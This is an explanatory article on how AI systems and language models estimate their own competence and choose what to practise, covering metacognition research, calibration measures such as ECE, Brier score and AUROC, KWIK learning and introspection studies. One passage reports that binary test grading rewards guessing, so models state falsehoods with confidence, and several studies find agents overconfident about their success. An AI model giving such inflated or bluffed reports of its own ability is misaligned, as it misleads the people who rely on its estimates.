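# How AI systems assess their own weaknesses and choose what to learn

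## What it means for an AI to assess itself and direct its own learning

In artificial intelligence, self-directed learning is learning in which the system, rather than its developers, makes some of the choices about goals, tasks, data or method. The system usually bases these choices on a competence estimate, which is its own estimate of the probability that it will succeed at a given task. Even a rough estimate lets the system focus its practice on tasks it does badly. Researchers were building such systems by the early 1990s, but most current work applies the idea to language models.

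A language model is a large neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Its abilities depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An agent is a language model inside a larger program that lets it act. *Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the model as the agent's decision-making core, to which developers can add a long-term memory and tools such as a Python interpreter.

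Agents can learn in two ways. The first changes the model's weights. In fine-tuning, developers continue training a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples so that its answers come to resemble them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, each attempt receives a score, called a reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward is checkable when a program can compute it, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running code against tests. The second way keeps the weights fixed and changes the agent's instructions, its stored notes on past attempts, or its library of tools. An agent can in this sense learn some geometry by saving a note about it, and it loses that knowledge if someone wipes its memory.

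### The loop

Suppose a mathematics assistant is good at algebra and poor at geometry (the figures here are invented). To direct its own improvement, it would go through five steps.

1. Estimate competence. The assistant gives its chance of success on each of 200 problems, half of them algebra and half geometry. The estimates average 90% for algebra and 80% for geometry.
2. Find a weakness. The assistant attempts the problems, and a checking program marks 91 algebra answers and 48 geometry answers correct. Geometry is a weakness, meaning a kind of task on which a system fails repeatedly, as opposed to a single failure. Sorting the 52 wrong answers narrows it further, since most of them involve circles.
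3. Choose or create practice. The assistant picks circle problems out of a problem bank, or writes new ones. The selection and order of the tasks a system trains on is its curriculum.
4. Learn. Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on those problems changes the weights.
5. Assess again. On fresh problems the geometry score comes out at 70. The assistant also repeats the algebra test, because training on one subject can damage another, and the new results feed the next round of estimates.

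Without the checker in this example, the assistant would have relied on its own estimates, which put geometry only ten points behind algebra when the real gap was 43, and it might well have practised something else. Few systems carry out all five steps by themselves, and developers can take over any step.

### Monitoring and control

Psychologists study the human version of this loop as metacognition, or "thinking about thinking". Modern research on it goes back to a 1979 article by John Flavell. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, July 2026) applies the idea to language models as two interacting processes. Monitoring forms judgments of uncertainty, performance or progress, and control uses those judgments to plan, pick a strategy or shift effort. Of the five steps, estimating, finding the weakness and reassessing are monitoring, and choosing the practice is control.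 Learning is the ordinary process that both oversee.

In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) define monitoring and control more exactly, by the direction in which information flows between two levels of a system. The lower level performs the task, and only the upper level has a model of the other. Monitoring is the flow upward and control is the flow downward. Control brings back no information, so a system with control alone, such as a training schedule that runs to the end whatever the results, cannot detect that its instructions are failing. A system can also have monitoring alone, which Nelson and Narens compare to a time traveller who can watch history but not touch it. One example is a system that produces a confidence score but never uses it.

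Their account of study resembles the loop above. A student judges how well they have learned an item, compares that with the mastery the test will demand, and keeps studying until the two match. The student acts on the judgment whether or not it is accurate. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens report, college students had to study each item until they were sure they would recall everything on the test, but they recalled only 49%. Each student had only one session per item, so the figure may overstate or understate recall after ordinary revision, but a learner who overestimates their mastery will still stop studying too early.

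None of this requires consciousness. Liu and colleagues treat metacognition as a function that a system can perform without awareness. They also complain that the literature on language models uses the word loosely, often just for a model revising its own draft. They conclude that the models are "not yet capable of robust metacognition".

The self-assessment "module" that diagrams of such systems tend to show need not be a distinct part. It may be a separate program, such as a script that tallies scores by topic, or a trained add-on. Liu and colleagues describe a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, which improved decisions about when to call a tool. Other developers use a second model, with one model planning the approach to a mathematics problem and another solving it. Sometimes the module is only a prompt to the same model. Telling a model in its instructions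 that it has good metacognition made its stated uncertainty match its internal uncertainty somewhat better. A tally of checked answers can correctly measure a model's geometry ability even when the model misjudges it, while a prompted model judges its geometry with the same weights that produced the mistakes.

### From curious learners to competence reports

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an early working example. One neural network predicted how the surroundings would respond to an action, and a second, the "confidence module", estimated how reliable those predictions were. The part that chose actions earned reward for improvements in reliability, which are close to what researchers now call learning progress. In a test in an artificial world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random, prediction error fell up to ten times faster than with random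 exploration, because the learner concentrated on the states where its predictions could still get better.

Schmidhuber's learner used numbers to guide its learning but had no explanation of why a prediction had failed. Meta-AQUA, a program that read short stories and tried to explain the events in them, also explained its own failures. In *Introspective multistrategy learning*, Cox and Ram (1999) describe how it diagnosed a failure, used the diagnosis to set explicit learning goals, and made a plan from those goals.

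In one story, a police dog barks at a vase. Meta-AQUA's stored knowledge covered only dogs barking at living things that threatened them, so it hypothesised that the vase had threatened the dog. The story later revealed that the dog barked because it had detected marijuana. The program then matched a trace of its own reasoning against stored patterns of reasoning failure. The match identified three faults: a definition of barking that was too narrow, a situation for which the program had no explanation, and a memory index that had retrieved the threat explanation in the wrong circumstances.

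Meta-AQUA used these to set itself goals. It had to reconcile its definition of barking with the dog in the story, and to distinguish the two explanations, which first required a general version of the new one. A planner then ordered the repairs. The program broadened the definition, generalised the new explanation, stored it, and re-indexed both explanations against each other. Re-indexing first would have filed the explanations under a definition that was about to change. When a dog in a later story barked at a refrigerator, Meta-AQUA predicted contraband before the text mentioned any.

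Cox and Ram tested the program on 166 computer-generated stories in six runs. The program went through each run's stories three times, once with learning goals, once with no goals and the repairs called in random order, and once with no learning. It earned a point for raising a question about an odd or interesting event, a second for any answer, and a third for an answer the researchers judged correct. It averaged 93.7 points per run with learning goals, 76.0 with random repairs, and 46.7 with no learning. In the run with the most interactions between repairs, the version with goals gave 25 correct answers after 8 learning episodes, while the random version gave 7 correct answers after 26 episodes.

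Goals therefore seem to have helped, but it is hard to say how much. The extra improvement over random repair was 13% in one run and 308% in another, and the comparison removed both the goals and the sensible ordering, so it cannot separate their effects. Cox and Ram stress that badly ordered learning can be worse than none. That happened on a single story (6 points against 7), but random repair beat no learning in all six full runs. Meta-AQUA also lacked the fifth step of the loop, which is to test whether a repair worked. The published algorithm ends with "Evaluate Learning (not implemented)".

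Twenty years later DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded work on the first step. It announced its Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme in January 2019. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019) reported plans for demonstrations on military platforms, and the contracts reported in its *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* total about $21 million. According to DARPA's web page *CAML*, the programme, now finished, aimed to build a system with a record of its abilities, the conditions under which it had learned them, and the situations in which its strategies apply.

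In DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), programme manager Jiangying Zhou explained the programme's purpose with the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. The first car reports that it distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy, based on more than 1,000 attempts. The second reports 99%, based on fewer than 100. If both figures came from independent trials in such weather, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 88–92% for the first car and 94% or more for the second, so the second would still be the better choice. A high score from only ten attempts would be much weaker evidence, so the report should include the number of attempts. DARPA wanted machines that could describe their competence to a human partner, who would do most of the acting on that estimate. The programme's description did not include machines choosing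 their own training.

### Four degrees of self-direction

AI systems vary widely in how much they decide for themselves. STaR, a method that Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, is at the bottom of the scale. It has a language model attempt a fixed set of problems and then fine-tunes the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The model learns from its own output but does not direct that learning. As Liu and van der Schaar point out, it does not assess its abilities, and the order of the problems comes from outside.

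At the first degree, a system picks its tasks from a fixed pool. Schmidhuber's learner does this, with its 100 states as the pool. The mathematics assistant would do the same if it drew its circle problems from a bank, and its developers could then read the whole bank before training began.

Developers lose that possibility at the second degree, where the system writes new tasks within a fixed domain. Liu and van der Schaar cite 2024 robotics work by Faldor and colleagues in which a language model generates the learning tasks. The developers still decide what the tasks are about.

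A system at the third degree sets its own goals. Voyager, which Wang and colleagues built in 2023, is an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It keeps track of what it can already do, proposes what to attempt next, and saves each new skill as Python code. It did better than versions that were given a curriculum, including one designed by experts. Liu and van der Schaar, who argue for giving agents more control over their learning, take this as a sign that self-chosen goals bring more varied and lasting progress, but they call the evidence preliminary. Voyager can't change how it learns, and applies the same routine of exploring and saving skills to every goal.

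The fourth degree is changing that routine. Meta-AQUA did this in a limited way: it chose and ordered its learning methods to suit each failure, but only from a set its designers had supplied. It also couldn't choose what it read, because a separate program generated every story. The degrees therefore don't strictly build on one another. A system can control its methods without influencing its tasks, or, like Voyager, influence its tasks without controlling its methods.

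## Ways a system can estimate its own competence

A competence estimate depends on what the system knows at the time. The mathematics assistant could give itself a 60% chance on a circle problem it has just read, 85% after finding the right formula in its notes, and 30% after two failed attempts, and all three estimates could be reasonable. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, put this dependence into their definition. They call the quantity P(IS), for "probability that I succeed":

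P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | the information available when asked)

The bar means "given". The information might be only the task description, or it might also include the relevant files, a half-finished attempt or a proposed solution. The agent making the estimate and the agent doing the task can have different instructions. The estimate counts as self-assessment because both agents run on the same model.

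P(IS) extends P(IK), for "I know", which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) defined in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* as the probability that a model will answer a given question correctly. A model's answers vary between runs, so the true value is the fraction that are correct, such as two-thirds if 20 of 30 sampled answers are right. A high value does not always mean knowledge. If asked for a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that named a random integer in that range would be right about three times in four.

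P(IK) suits trivia, where the model only has to recall an answer. Fixing a bug takes a chain of file edits, commands and test runs, and one bad step can spoil the rest. Researchers can also collect 30 answers to a trivia question quickly, but a single attempt at one of Kaddour and colleagues' coding tasks could take 15 minutes.

A system can estimate its competence before it attempts a task or after it has a result to look at. Extra information sometimes improves the estimate. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, and its estimated probability of knowing the answer, called P(IK), was 18%. With a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, it rose to 78%. But a finished attempt can also mislead. On one of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, an agent that could read the code but not run it estimated a 45% chance of success, because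 the fix depended on an exact setting name that it could not look up. A second agent saw the completed fix and estimated 82%, but the fix failed.

Estimates made before and after attempting a task are harder to tell apart in models that reason at length before answering. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had to switch off hidden reasoning for short coding tasks because a model could otherwise solve the whole task before giving its "in-advance" estimate.

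### Five methods

**Token probabilities.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as the model's estimate that the answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues found these probabilities well calibrated in their largest models on a wide range of tests. But the format mattered a lot, and replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

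Free-form answers are harder, because the model splits its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Kadavath and colleagues addressed this by adding a second question. The model first writes an answer, then sees the question and that answer together and chooses between "(A) True" and "(B) False". They use the probability of "(A)" as the estimate and call it P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, this estimate was mostly near 50%. Examples improved its calibration, and showing the model five of its own answers for comparison helped on short questions, though less on code and long mathematics.

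The method works only if the developer provides access to the probabilities, and later training can distort them. Models trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences looked very badly calibrated, but flattening all their probabilities by one fixed amount largely corrected this on three tests.

**A stated percentage.** The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Studies of agents rely on this because it works with any model and at any point in a task. But the model generates the number as it does any other text, and the estimates tend to be coarse. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which more than 75% of the answers on a 0–100 scale fell on just three values. A 0–20 scale gave more informative estimates. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, the estimates one model gave in advance averaged 99%, so they could hardly be used to rank tasks by difficulty.

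**Agreement among repeated samples.** If the mathematics assistant attempts the circle problem ten times and gets 24π seven times, its self-consistency is 70%, which becomes the estimate of its competence. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it does require ten attempts and a way to tell whether two answers match. Numbers are easy to compare. Prose has to be compared by meaning, and two pieces of code can look different but do the same thing. The result also depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. Near zero, almost every sample is identical, so agreement is not evidence of competence.

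The worst failure is a mistake the model makes every time. If the model has the wrong formula for the area of a sector, it may give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten.

Developers can use past outcomes to train a **probe or an extra output, called a head,** that estimates the model's competence from its internal activity. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and graded them. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then added a head to the model and fine-tuned both to predict the label from the question alone.

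Given two new trivia questions, one that the model usually got right and one that it didn't, the head ranked them correctly 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored only 61% on a story-completion test, but training it on that test as well raised this to 85%. On unfamiliar kinds of task, its probabilities were often badly off, and mostly too low. The method requires access to the model's weights and a large stock of graded answers, ideally from the kind of task being assessed. Further training of the model can also make the head out of date.

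**A system can use its record on similar tasks.** The assistant solved 48 of its 100 geometry problems, so it estimates a 48% chance of solving the next one. This requires only a way to check answers and a count of the correct ones. But it is hard to decide which tasks are similar. Most of the assistant's failures involved circles, so 48% is probably too high for a circle problem and too low for a triangle problem. The assistant also has no record for kinds of tasks it has never tried.

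A system can also estimate its competence by looking up similar past cases. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) retrieved the five most similar graded examples, put them in the prompt and asked for a percentage confidence that the answer was correct. When Qwen3-32B predicted whether a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had answered correctly, the examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 81.1% and improved its calibration. However, models do not reliably use such a record. When Barkan and colleagues left past successes and failures in the prompt, only some models became less overconfident.

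### Accurate or "I don't know"

None of the five methods comes with a guarantee. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) worked out what a guarantee would require. In their framework, KWIK, the learner starts with an error tolerance ε, a permitted failure probability δ, and a set of possible rules that includes the true one. An adversary picks the true rule, then picks an input at each step.

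1. The learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know".
2. A prediction must be within ε of the truth. A single worse one makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
3. After an "I don't know", the learner observes the output, possibly with noise.
4. The total number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a fixed bound. Ideally this bound grows only polynomially as ε and δ shrink and the set of rules becomes more complex.

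The second condition rules out bluffing, and the fourth stops the learner from ducking every question.

One of their examples is a bar owner who wants to predict fights. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever present, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who they are. With three patrons, Ann, Ben and Cal, there are six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The learner keeps a list of the pairs that fit everything it has seen, and it makes a prediction only when they all imply the same outcome.

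Suppose Ann is the instigator and Cal the peacemaker. On the first night all three come in. The peacemaker must be among them, so the learner predicts no fight, although it has no data yet. On the second night Ann and Ben come in. Two of the six pairs imply a fight and four do not, so the learner answers "I don't know". A fight breaks out, which means that Cal is the peacemaker. On the third night Ann and Cal come in, and the learner correctly predicts no fight, even though it still can't tell whether Ann or Ben is the instigator. When Ann later comes in alone, the learner answers "I don't know" once more. She starts a fight, which identifies her as the instigator, and after that the learner can predict every case.

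Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one of the six pairs, so the learner needs at most five. With ten patrons there are 90 pairs, and the limit is 89. A learner that memorised the outcome for each group might need one for each of the 1,024 groups.

This matters most when the learner's own choices determine what data it gets. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a learner looks for the cheapest of three routes. It walks the middle one, which costs 13, fits a plausible rule to the costs along the way, and estimates that the top route costs 14. The top route actually costs 12, but the learner has no reason to try it, so it never finds out. A KWIK learner would recognize that its data don't determine the cost of the top route, and would try it. A system that uses its competence estimates to choose what to practice can likewise fail to collect the data that would correct a wrong estimate.

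Keeping the accuracy guarantee can require a KWIK learner to answer "I don't know" very often. Suppose a rule consists of n yes/no conditions that must all hold. A learner that is allowed to guess can learn the rule with at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) "I don't know" answers. For 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million "I don't know" answers. The guarantee also fails if the true rule is not in the starting set, and nobody can write down a suitable set for a large language model.

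One of Li and colleagues' results does carry over, and it says how long a record of successes has to be. They treat the success rate as the bias of a coin. To be within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

T ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent trials. For 95% confidence that comes to 185 trials to get within ten percentage points, and 738 to get within five. The assistant's 100 geometry problems guarantee only about 14 points either way, though an ordinary confidence interval would be somewhat narrower, at about 10. The formula also assumes that the coin stays the same. A system in training is changing its own success rate, so its older trials gradually stop counting.

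### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

Some questions are hard for everybody, so an estimator that has learned which ones can predict most models' failures without knowing anything about the particular model. Kadavath and colleagues worried that this might explain their own results, and tested it with two models, A and B, that had the same size and design but different training data. Among trivia questions that only one of the two got right, each model gave estimates about six percentage points higher on average for the questions it alone could answer, so a little of the signal was specific to the model. They also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model A predicted its own successes better than model B did, but the two predicted model B's successes equally well.

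In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) developed a general test of privileged access, meaning information about a system that the system can use and an outside observer cannot. They fine-tuned a model to predict features of its own behaviour, such as the second character of its reply, whether it would continue a sequence with an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option. They then fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. Both models had the same evidence, so if the first predicted itself better on new tasks, it was presumably using internal information.

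Binder and colleagues found that Llama 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More training data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on another model's answers, without teaching it anything about the change. Its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. This second result is more interesting for a system that keeps learning, because a self-estimate that did not change with the system would soon be useless.

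The advantage holds only in a narrow range of cases. Models could not predict features of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama itself at predicting whether Llama would give in when a user pushed back (76.5% against 74.5%).

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then identifies the relevant feature. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that such a simulation would use privileged information, but distinguishes it from monitoring, in which a system tracks the process that produces its answers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It attributes models' success at predicting themselves to access to their own learned abstractions, which doesn't require awareness of their processing.

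An experiment in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) supports the more modest reading. Researchers fine-tuned a model on 500 prompts to begin its replies with arbitrary words. The model could then answer questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", although it had never trained on such questions. It had learned to associate a prompt with a word, and the association carried over to questions about itself.

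Simulation would also be of limited help in judging competence. A model could use it to predict its own answer, but whether that answer is right depends on the world. At best, the model could detect how far its possible answers agree. This would be an internal version of the agreement method that takes little compute, and it would also miss any mistake the model makes every time.

Models show less privileged access to their own abilities in tests of whether they can predict their own correctness. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama scored 77.6% and Qwen scored 78.2%. When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

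In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons can hide a real effect. The models in their study were right or wrong together on 75–80% of questions, so a probe on one model can predict another's success fairly well. They therefore trained probes as usual but scored them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a probe on the model's own activity beat the best probe on another model's, closing about 5% of the gap between that probe's score and a perfect one. On mathematics questions, it had no advantage. This makes sense if a model's knowledge of facts depends on what it happened to memorise, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem itself. The result on factual questions also fits the small effect that Kadavath and colleagues saw on trivia.

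Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted tests that psychologists use on animals, which require neither special training nor self-reports. In his Delegate Game, a model sees a teammate's past results and then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman compared each model's choices with its results on an earlier test, controlling for visible cues such as topic, question length and human difficulty ratings. Many of the 17 models showed a significant correlation, but it never exceeded 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 when he instead compared the choices with how uncertain the model's answer probabilities had been.

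The models often relied on surface cues instead, and sometimes misread them. Several passed on questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the better player would have been alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets.

Ackerman's second game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and has to choose a different one, without seeing the original. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. For three OpenAI models, none of the other strategies he considered, such as picking at random, could explain the result.

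These findings are weaker evidence of privileged access than Binder and colleagues' results. Ackerman could remove only the cues he had thought to measure, while Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the first one's behaviour, and that model could use any cue. Ackerman also notes that developers may have trained some models to recognise the kinds of question they are bad at.

Results from 2026 are mixed on whether models have an advantage in explaining or predicting their own behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour better than explanations from other models, including stronger ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran Binder and colleagues' test on two small models, using claims about how each behaves, and found no advantage for self-prediction.

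For a system choosing what to practise, a good record of its past behaviour may matter more than privileged access to its own workings. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models their own measured history and asked them to predict how they would behave on a set of evaluations. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour. When a single outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, made the predictions from the same histories, the correlation was 0.28.

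## How to measure whether a self-estimate is good

A single result can't show whether an estimate was right. If the mathematics assistant gives itself a 70% chance on a circle problem and gets it wrong, the estimate may still have been correct. Over many tasks, a tester can check calibration, which is whether the stated percentages match the success rates, and discrimination, which is whether the tasks the assistant got right had higher estimates than the tasks it got wrong. An assessor, meaning whatever produces the estimates, can do perfectly on one and fail completely on the other.

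### Four scores and two assessors

Suppose the assessor gives task i an estimate pᵢ between 0 and 1, and the result yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(success | estimate = p) = p, for every p.

Few tasks share exactly the same estimate, so researchers group similar estimates into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between estimate and success rate, with larger bins counting for more:

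ECE = Σ (tasks in bin / all tasks) × |success rate in bin − average estimate in bin|

Overconfidence needs no bins and keeps its sign:

overconfidence = average of pᵢ − average of yᵢ

The Brier score is the average squared distance between estimate and result, so lower is better:

Brier score = average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and 1 means that every success outranks every failure. The 86% that Kadavath and colleagues' trained head reached on trivia was an AUROC.

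Suppose a system succeeds at three of ten tasks. Assessor A predicts a 30% chance of success on every task. Assessor B predicts 90% on the three successes and 70% on the seven failures.

| | A | B | B after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate on successes | 30% | 90% | 95% |
| Estimate on failures | 30% | 70% | 5% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.346 | 0.0025 |
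| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

B is 10 points too low on the successes and 70 points too high on the failures, so its ECE is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.52. Squaring the same gaps gives its Brier score, 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.49 = 0.346. A is 70 points too low on the successes and 30 points too high on the failures, so its Brier score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

A scores better than B on every measure except AUROC, but it doesn't help in choosing what to practise because it rates all ten tasks the same. B gives lower estimates to exactly the seven tasks that need work. A is safer for predicting how often the system will fail, because B's average estimate of 76% would lead a developer to expect seven or eight successes instead of three.

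The ECE figure also depends on the bins. If one wide bin held both of B's estimates, the error on the successes would partly cancel the error on the failures, and the ECE would drop from 0.52 to 0.46. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. For one image classifier, the usual 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that. Finer bins need more data because each one holds fewer tasks. Published calibration errors are therefore best read as minimums, and they can be compared only if they were binned the same way.

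### What rescaling can repair

The third column of the table shows B after Platt scaling, a standard correction that Guo and colleagues describe. It converts each estimate p to log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), then stretches and shifts the result:

new estimate = σ(az + b)

Here σ turns log-odds back into a probability, and a developer fits a and b to tasks with known results. With a = 4.36 and b = −6.64, B's 70% becomes 5% and its 90% becomes 95%. The shift b is necessary in this case because temperature scaling, a popular version that only multiplies the log-odds by a, cannot move an estimate from above 50% to below it.

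Nothing similar can repair A. Whatever a formula does to 30%, all ten tasks still get the same number.

The Brier score includes both kinds of fault. Kumar and colleagues note that it is the sum of a squared calibration error and the uncertainty about the result that remains once the estimate is known. A's score of 0.21 comes entirely from remaining uncertainty, while B's score of 0.346 comes entirely from miscalibration, which is why rescaling removes nearly all of B's score.

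Real assessors usually have both faults. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex review finished code fixes and estimate whether each would work. The estimates had an ECE of 0.42 and an AUROC of 0.58. Platt scaling cut the ECE to 0.01, but it preserves the order of the estimates, so it could not improve the AUROC. The corrected assessor is close to A because it is right about the overall failure rate but not much better than chance at finding the failures. Its Brier score before the correction was 0.40. Giving the agent's actual success rate of 35% as every estimate would have scored 0.23, although nobody could have known that rate without trying the tasks.

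### Which scores reward honesty

A system that learns from its scores will drift towards whatever estimates score well, so it matters whether the honest estimate is the best one to give. With the Brier score it is. Suppose the system's real estimate of its chance is p, and the number it reports is r. With probability p it succeeds and the penalty is (1 − r)². Otherwise the penalty is r². The expected score is

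p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when r = p. If the real estimate is 70%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, a report of 90% has 0.25, and a report of 100% has 0.30.

This works because the distance is squared. If the penalty were the plain distance between report and result, the expected penalty would be p + (1 − 2p)r. For any p above one half, this falls as r rises, so the best report is always 100%. At p = 70%, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for an honest report and only 0.30 for a report of 100%.

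ECE does not reward honesty either. A system can get a perfect ECE of 0, as A does, by reporting its overall success rate for every task and discarding what it can tell about individual tasks. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so an assessor that gave 100% to every success and 99% to every failure would have an AUROC of 1.

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", without asking for a probability. A guess with a chance p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" however small p is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this grading is why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence even after training meant to stop it. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew,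 and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. A random date would be right about once in 365 tries, so under the usual grading it would still score better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then pays only if

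p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t.

A mistake loses one point at a threshold of 50%, three points at 75% (the paper misprints this as two), and nine at 90%. The question has to state the threshold because the heavier the penalty, the more often a model should decline to answer. This grading checks only whether the model's confidence is above or below the threshold, while the Brier score checks the confidence value itself. Some researchers have built a score of that kind into the training reward.

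Right-or-wrong grading provably rewards guessing, but the proof doesn't show how much of the overconfidence in today's models comes from this grading and how much comes from other parts of their training.

### Allowing for how hard the task is

AUROC also has a weakness, because a low score can mean either poor self-assessment or just poor performance on the task. Psychologists encountered this problem when they compared people's confidence on easy and hard tasks. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) illustrates it with an extreme case. Someone who performs at chance on a two-choice task gets half the answers right by luck, so no amount of self-knowledge could separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

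Signal detection theory, a standard model of two-choice decisions, makes the link exact. Suppose a system must decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each sentence produces internal evidence, represented as a single number. The numbers for each kind of sentence form a bell curve. Positive sentences tend to produce higher numbers than negative ones, but the two curves overlap. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), which measures skill at the task. The system answers "positive" above some cut-off and "negative" below it. An ideal assessor would be more confident the further the evidence lies from the cut-off.

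When d′ is large, nearly all mistakes lie close to the cut-off, where confidence is low, but when d′ is small, the curves overlap so much that many mistakes come with strong evidence for the wrong answer. If the cut-off is midway between the curves, a system with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time, and its confidence can have an AUROC of at most about 0.66. With a d′ of 2, it is right 84% of the time, and the maximum AUROC is about 0.80.

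The M-ratio corrects for this. From the confidence ratings alone, a researcher works out what d′ an ideal assessor would have needed to produce them. This is meta-d′, and

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If a system with a d′ of 2 has an AUROC of only 0.66, its confidence is as informative as that of an ideal assessor with a d′ of 1, so its M-ratio is about 0.5. This means that its confidence ratings reflect only half of the evidence behind its answers. With an M-ratio of 1, they would reflect all of it.

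The correction works fairly well in people. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on large sets of human data. From the hardest to the easiest version of a task, AUROC rose by an average of 2.29 standard deviations, while the M-ratio fell by 0.18, a slight overcorrection. All the measures needed a fair amount of data. When each was calculated separately from odd and even trials, the average correlation between the two results was 0.86 with 100 trials but only 0.42 with 50.

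Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied the M-ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings carried most but not all of the available information. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC changed from task to task along with d′, while the M-ratio showed no significant change. AUROC alone would therefore have suggested that these models assessed their own answers better on some tasks than on others. The two measures also ranked some results differently. DeepSeek judging sentiment had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio than Mistral judging speech and writing.

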